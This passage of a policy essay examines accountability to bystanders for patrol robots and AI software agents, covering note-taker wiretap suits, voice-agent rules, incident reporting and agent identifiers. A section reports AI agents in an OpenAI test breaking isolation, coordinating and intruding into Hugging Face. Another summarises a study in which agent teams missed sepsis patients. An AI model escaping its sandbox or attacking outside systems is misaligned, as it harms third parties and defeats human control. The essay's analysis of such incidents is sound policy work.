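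Under Knightscope's later terms, if someone damages a robot, the client must help the company "to the fullest extent possible" to identify the person and recover the cost. Knightscope pays for repairs the first time and the client pays after that, so both have a reason to pursue the culprit.

Blocking a robot can lead to an arrest. On 14 October 2026, Carolyn Marvin, a 78-year-old retired professor, stood in front of a delivery robot on a Philadelphia sidewalk to protest the replacement of human workers. Police asked her to move and arrested her when she refused, according to the Daily Tribune. She is contesting a charge of disorderly conduct and argues that the Constitution protects her protest.

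Catching vandals is legitimate, because tipping over a robot that weighs as much as two people is dangerous and the owner is entitled to compensation. But a bystander harmed by a robot has no comparable help. Under Knightscope's later terms, clients report problems through the company's online interface, which has live support at all hours. Bystanders have no login, and the terms include no other way for them to report problems.

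She could ask a public client for the video under a records law, but this may take too long. When MuckRock requested documents about Huntington Park's robot on 20 June 2019, the city extended its deadline and sent the first ones on 1 August. Under the two-week limit in its standard terms, Knightscope could have deleted any video from the day of the request by 4 July, four weeks before the city sent those documents.

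A workable complaint route would not cost much. The client could put a telephone number and the robot's identification number on the machine, and tell staff to save the relevant video as soon as someone complains. The Stanford report identified the robot as machine number 13, so Knightscope was already numbering its robots in 2016. Someone other than the person who runs the robot should decide on the complaint, and the client should set a deadline for the reply.

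### What mandatory reports would add

Complaints still depend on bystanders coming forward. A duty to report incidents would shift the burden to the companies that hold the data. A federal programme in the United States requires such reports for automated vehicles, but none seems to cover patrol robots.

Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, has required makers and operators to report certain crashes if a vehicle's automated system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. Under the 2025 version of the order, companies have five days to report the most serious crashes, including any in which an automated vehicle hits a pedestrian. They report less serious ones monthly. NHTSA publishes the data, though companies can ask it to withhold confidential details.

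Cruise, a robotaxi company, shows why incident reporting needs a regulator that can enforce it. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about six metres while trying to pull over. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, left out the dragging. California suspended the company's driverless permits that month. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million civil penalty over its incomplete reports, and later a $500,000 criminal fine for a false one.

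Nobody could have punished Knightscope in this way for leaving something out of its Stanford report, because no regulator had required the report. It may have been accurate, but the public had to take the company's word for it. A regulator could have asked for the log and the video, and asked the mall about the other child.

Reports would also show how often incidents happen. Even if the K5s' first 35,000 hours really had been free of incidents, the true rate could still have been up to three in that time, by a standard statistical rule at 95 per cent confidence. This is about one incident for every 16 months that a robot operates around the clock. To estimate the rate more precisely, regulators would need reports from all makers, along with the hours their robots had worked.

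A reporting system for patrol robots would need to cover more than the one for cars, because many of the harms are not collisions. It would have to include calls for help that nobody answered within, say, a minute, and mistaken alerts that led a guard or police officer to stop someone. Makers could reasonably object to reporting every false alarm, but a rule limited to physical contact, unanswered calls and such stops would produce far fewer reports.

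Crash reporting also has a known weakness that would carry over to security robots. Companies whose machines record more data discover more incidents, so an honest maker with good sensors can look worse than a careless one. If a K5 registered no vibration when a toddler ran into it, there would be no report unless a person noticed the collision. Regulators would therefore need to accept reports from bystanders and hospitals too, and compare them with the makers' reports.

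The reports would also help clients. With a public register, New York's police could have found the Palo Alto collision before they declared that their K5 had no known safety issues.

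## What carries over to software agents that deal with strangers

A software agent is an AI system that takes actions for a user or company, such as making phone calls, joining meetings or working on other computers. Like a patrol robot, it can affect people who never chose to deal with it. A voice agent may ring someone who has never heard of the company behind it, and a note-taking agent may record everyone in a video meeting because one guest uses it. An organisation can also be a bystander, if an agent gets into its computer systems.

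The case for applying the findings about patrol robots to these agents is an argument by analogy:

1. A patrol robot acts for somebody absent, affects people outside the contract and can seem more capable or authorised than it is. Its bystanders therefore need notice, a way to reach a human and someone who answers for harm.
2. Software agents share these features.
3. So their bystanders need the same protections.

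Premise 2 is easy to support. A meeting guest has no contract with the company that makes another guest's note-taking software. Someone who phones a restaurant and reaches a fluent voice agent will probably assume that the restaurant runs the agent and that the agent can promise a refund, whether or not anyone authorized it to.

The conclusion is less certain, because a robot's body and fixed location also affect which protections work. For example, a sign at a car park entrance is useful because the robot stays in the car park.

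### Where software differs from a robot

Bystanders can see and hear a K5, which is bulky and hums, but they may never notice a software agent. A program that transcribes a conversation on someone else's laptop gives no sign that it is running unless its maker adds one.

Agents are also easy to copy, so an error that is rare per encounter can happen often. A robot that meets 500 people a day and wrongly accuses one in 10,000 would make this mistake about once every 20 days. A voice agent with the same error rate that makes a million calls a day would make it about 100 times a day.

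A patrol robot stays on a mapped site under one set of laws, while an online meeting can include people in several states or countries. It is then unclear which state's recording law applies, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Notetaking Poses Wiretapping, Discovery, and Ethical Pitfalls*.

Software agents' speed makes them harder to supervise. A patrol robot's remote monitor may have time to speak to a man in a garage before the robot reaches him. A software agent can send hundreds of messages in a minute, so a human who has to approve each one will either slow the agent down or stop reading the messages.

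People can often walk around a robot, but an employee can't easily leave a meeting to avoid a customer's note-taking agent, and a patient can't avoid an agent that reads her hospital record.

Consent is much easier to get in software, however. A meeting program has a list of everyone on the call and could ask each of them for consent before recording, which a mall cannot do with its shoppers. The main excuse for recording a crowd without consent, that asking everyone is impractical, is therefore much weaker for note-taking software.

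### Note-takers that ask only the host

Otter.ai, a Californian company, makes a note-taker that joins video meetings and transcribes them. According to company figures reported by Michigan Public (2025), about 25 million people use its transcription tools, which have processed more than a billion meetings.

Justin Brewer, who was not one of those users, took part in a Zoom meeting in February 2025 in which someone else used the note-taker, and he sued on 15 August. His complaint, *Brewer v. Otter.ai, Inc* (2025), alleges that the software sometimes asked only the meeting's host for permission and sometimes asked nobody. Advance notices to participants were off by default, and only the host could stop the recording. In its privacy policy, Otter told account holders to make sure they had the necessary permission from co-workers, friends and others. The complaint points out that a rival, Read.ai,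 lets anyone in a meeting stop the recording.

Brewer also complains that he had no reason to suspect that Otter, and not only the person using it, would keep his words and train its software on them. ZwillGen's *The First Major AI Meeting Assistant Lawsuit* (2026) reports that other plaintiffs later joined the case, and that their combined complaint also alleges that Otter made voiceprints to recognise speakers from one meeting to the next.

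Otter replied that it merely provides a service at the direction of the account holder or host, and that the plaintiffs had not shown any injury because they did not plausibly claim to have disclosed private information (summarised in MLex's *Otter.ai files reply in support of dismissing US privacy claims*, 2026). The first argument has some force, since nobody would call the maker of a tape recorder an eavesdropper, but the comparison is limited because that maker does not receive the tapes.

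The court took a similar view on 13 August 2026. Judge Eumi K. Lee let the main claims against Otter.ai proceed under federal and Californian wiretapping law and Illinois's biometric data law (MLex, *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed*, 2026). Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026) explains that Otter could plausibly be treated as a third party under Californian law because it allegedly used conversations for its own products. Lee dismissed the computer-hacking claims but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them. She also found that several plaintiffs had not adequately pleaded a reasonable expectation of privacy, according to Mealey's *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (2026).

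At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true, so the ruling does not establish what Otter did. Other courts may also see the law differently. Bloomberg Government reports that some treat such companies as tools of the person using them, while others treat a company as an eavesdropper if it is merely able to use the data for itself.

The finding that a client's permission is not a bystander's consent also applies well to software note-takers, but American law only partly reflects it. The federal Wiretap Act generally allows a recording if one party to the conversation agrees, while California requires everyone in a confidential conversation to agree.

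Otter's note-taker at least appears in the list of participants, so people can object to it. Corporate lawyers have begun ejecting such bots before meetings start, according to PYMNTS's *The Meeting Bot Nobody Invited Is Now Exhibit A* (2026), citing The New York Times. Granola, another note-taker, captures sound from its user's computer and does not appear in the meeting. *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) describes a lawsuit alleging that Granola advertises this invisibility as a feature. Granola can post a message in the chat or a watermark on the video, but only if its customers switch these on. If people keep ejecting the bots they can see, note-takers like Granola will become more attractive, so a rule that applied only to visible bots could make matters worse.

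Asking everyone for consent to a note-taker gives any participant a veto, even though someone who is hard of hearing or working in a second language may need the transcript to take part. This is a good reason to allow live captions. The maker can provide captions without keeping the conversation or training on it, so it could ask separately about those uses. ZwillGen, a law firm, suggests that companies whose products depend on other people's consent should either obtain it themselves or prevent anyone from using the product without it.

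### Voice agents and the duty to disclose AI

American rules on voice agents depend largely on who started the call. The US telephone regulator (FCC, 2024) ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law on automated calls. A company therefore generally needs a person's consent before its voice agent calls their mobile phone, and the consent must be written if the call contains advertising. American law usually requires less of a patrol robot that speaks to someone in a park.

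In August 2026 the Club for Growth, a conservative political group, asked the FCC to waive the rule so that it could make non-commercial political calls to mobile phones without consent, including calls with AI voices. The FCC's *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026) invited responses until 19 October.

How hard it is to refuse also depends on how someone can withdraw consent. The FCC has let people withdraw it in any reasonable way. The FCC's *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026), a draft order for the commission's meeting on 30 September, would let callers specify a single method. Companies say that free-form requests are expensive to process. The National Consumer Law Center, a consumer advocacy group, accepts a single method if it is easy, automated and clearly disclosed. One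 reliable method may serve people better than ten that a company often overlooks, but the company could choose one that few people will find.

Hanging up on an automated call takes only seconds, but the total time spent across all calls is large. Americans received 4.2 billion automated calls and texts in April 2026, about 13 each, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026). If each took ten seconds to deal with, that would be nearly 12 million hours in a month. Many of these calls and texts were welcome, such as appointment reminders.

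Someone who has agreed to a call may still not know that an AI is speaking. In 2024, the FCC proposed requiring callers to disclose this during the call, and a bill pending in Congress in May 2026 would require it for automated calls in which AI imitates a human. The privacy group EPIC supports disclosure and also wants special consent rules for interactive AI and cloned voices, because it considers them riskier than a recorded message about a medical appointment. That distinction makes sense, since an interactive agent can respond to a person's doubts and keep pressing her.

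The rules on automated calls do not help a customer who makes the call herself. Eliza Taylor rang Domino's to order pizza, and the company ConverseNow allegedly intercepted and recorded the call. In August 2025 a federal court in California refused to dismiss her case, according to Wilson Sonsini's *U.S. Federal Court Allows CIPA Class Action Against AI Customer Service Provider* (2025). In a later suit that Bleicher and Landis describe, a woman who phoned a Chipotle restaurant heard that the call "will be recorded", but she argues that this did not tell her another company, SoundHound AI, would receive the conversation and use it to improve its models. A sign that mentions a patrol robot's cameras but not who receives the video leaves out the same kind of information.

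Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required makers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. The information must be clear and come no later than the first interaction. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small firms, whichever is lower).

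Article 50 would cover a voice agent that takes pizza orders, and probably a patrol robot that holds a conversation by itself. It probably would not cover a note-taker that only listens, although data protection law does cover one. The duty to disclose AI does not require the agent to explain what it is authorised to do or to put the caller through to a human, so a caller who knows she is talking to a machine may still be unable to get a mistake corrected.

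### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Disclosure rules are written for cases where someone intended the agent to deal with the outsider. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation group METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated had communicated with one another, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

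Hugging Face was in the position of a bystander. Notice and consent offer little protection in such a case, because OpenAI could not have warned the company about contact it had not planned. Protection depended on someone at OpenAI supervising the agents. No human could follow 1,200 agents without software that flags the dangerous ones, and such software can miss problems, as the alert filters for patrol robots can.

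Accountability has gone further in this case than it did after the toddler's collision in Palo Alto, where the only detailed explanation came from the robot's maker. An outside group has published its findings on the intrusion, and on 16 November California sued OpenAI. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. The court has not yet ruled on that claim. Penalties in a state's lawsuit usually go to the state, so Hugging Face might have to claim any losses separately.

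The outsider in this case was also a well-known technology company. A small charity might not notice that an agent had entered its server, and if it did, it might not be able to tell whose agent it was.

### Whether it helps to put someone in charge

When hundreds of agents work together, each may leave a problem for the others. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether it makes teams of AI agents less safe than a single agent, and whether putting one agent in charge of safety helps.

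In one task, the agents had to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Either a single agent did the work, or a team of one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. The software was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

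Of the 100 patients in the test data, 28 had sepsis. Treating 27 of them at $4,000 each and discharging everyone else at $500 each would cost an average of $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to trade money against the safety of patients who, like bystanders, had no say.

With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's software missed 16 or 17 more of the 28 sepsis patients than the single agent's did, a gap of 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. In a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A client therefore cannot predict how a team of agents will behave from tests of one agent, or even from tests of the team on another task.

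The table shows how much better various arrangements did than the ordinary team on the sepsis task, taking all five models together. The last column gives the share of the improvement that the researchers could attribute to testing the finished software, discovering harm to patients and trying to fix it.

| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught (percentage points) | Share explained by the three behaviours |
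|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 84% |
| Team with group chat | 12.5 (could be chance) | 74% |
| Team with safety lead | 26.4 | 76% |
| Team with written safety specification | 15.2 | 6% |
| Team with both lead and specification | 31.8 | 62% |

The safety lead was one of the eight programmers. It was responsible for the safety of the whole system and could change any file. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems.

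The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that the lead helped. An AI model judged from transcripts whether agents had tested, discovered or fixed anything. Runs with more testing may also have differed in other ways. In the news task, these three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model, and all the models came from Anthropic.

These results give only limited support to naming a responsible human. The lead was itself an AI agent, which worked as fast as the others and had access to everything they produced. Another arrangement looks more like a human supervisor at a distance. The programmers had to refer any safety concern to the project manager, who decided what to do. This did not reliably close the gap. A likely reason is that programmers who never test the finished software have few concerns to refer.

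Naming a human on a form would therefore probably do little to prevent harm. To serve as safety lead, a human would need to inspect the whole system and be able to change or stop it, and nobody has tested whether a human could keep up. Naming a human or a company is still useful for a separate reason: a court can question and punish them, which it cannot do to an AI safety lead. A company could appoint an AI agent as safety lead and name a human who is accountable for giving the agent enough power to do the job.

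### Identifiers and contact points

Someone harmed by an agent first has to find out whose it is. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Alan Chan and colleagues propose giving agents identifiers that could be linked to the person or company behind them. They also propose channels for reporting incidents and ways to undo an agent's actions. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), by Tobin South and colleagues, proposes extending existing login standards so that a website can check who sent an agent and what that person has allowed it to do.

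Checking a software agent's permissions would show the limits of its authority, which a patrol robot's badge does not show. A hotel's booking system, for example, could check that an agent may spend up to $300 for a named customer and refuse a $900 booking.

An identifier, like a call button on a patrol robot, is of little use to a bystander unless someone responds. Many websites publish a small file with an address for reporting security problems, and agents could carry something similar. The contact would need the power to stop the agent and preserve its logs. It should also serve people without accounts, since the lawsuit against Granola alleges that only account holders can opt out of having meetings used for training.

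The simplest objection to requiring a human contact for every agent is cost, since a student whose agent sends three emails cannot afford to staff a helpline. Lawmakers could limit the requirement to agents that approach many strangers or can do serious damage, and leave complaints about the rest to the makers of the underlying services.

The privacy objection is harder to answer. Someone may use an agent to look for a divorce lawyer or a new job, and an identifier that every website can read would let companies connect those searches. American telephone rules let a domestic violence shelter hide its number when it calls, for a similar reason. An agent's identifier could work like a licence plate, which lets the authorities look up the owner's name without displaying it. But, as with plates, anyone who logged the identifier often enough could track the agent's user. Using a different identifier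 for each website would make tracking harder, although the agent's maker would still hold the list that connects the identifiers.

Fraudsters will forge identifiers or leave them out, and the telephone network gives some idea of how much that matters. American phone companies must digitally sign calls on internet-based networks to show that the caller's number is genuine. Reported losses to impostor scams still exceeded $3.5 billion in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service. Scammers most often made contact by text message, which the signing rule does not cover. Signatures also don't stop scammers who call from real numbers, because they prove only that the number is genuine.

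Tracing the caller does not guarantee a penalty either. The FCC referred nine robocall cases to the Justice Department for collection between January 2018 and November 2023, and the department actively pursued two. Identifiers will therefore probably help most against companies that have a reputation and money to lose. With an identifier, the woman who phoned Chipotle would have known from the start that SoundHound was involved. Websites could turn away every agent without an identifier, which would hinder fraudsters but also shut out people with good reasons to stay anonymous.
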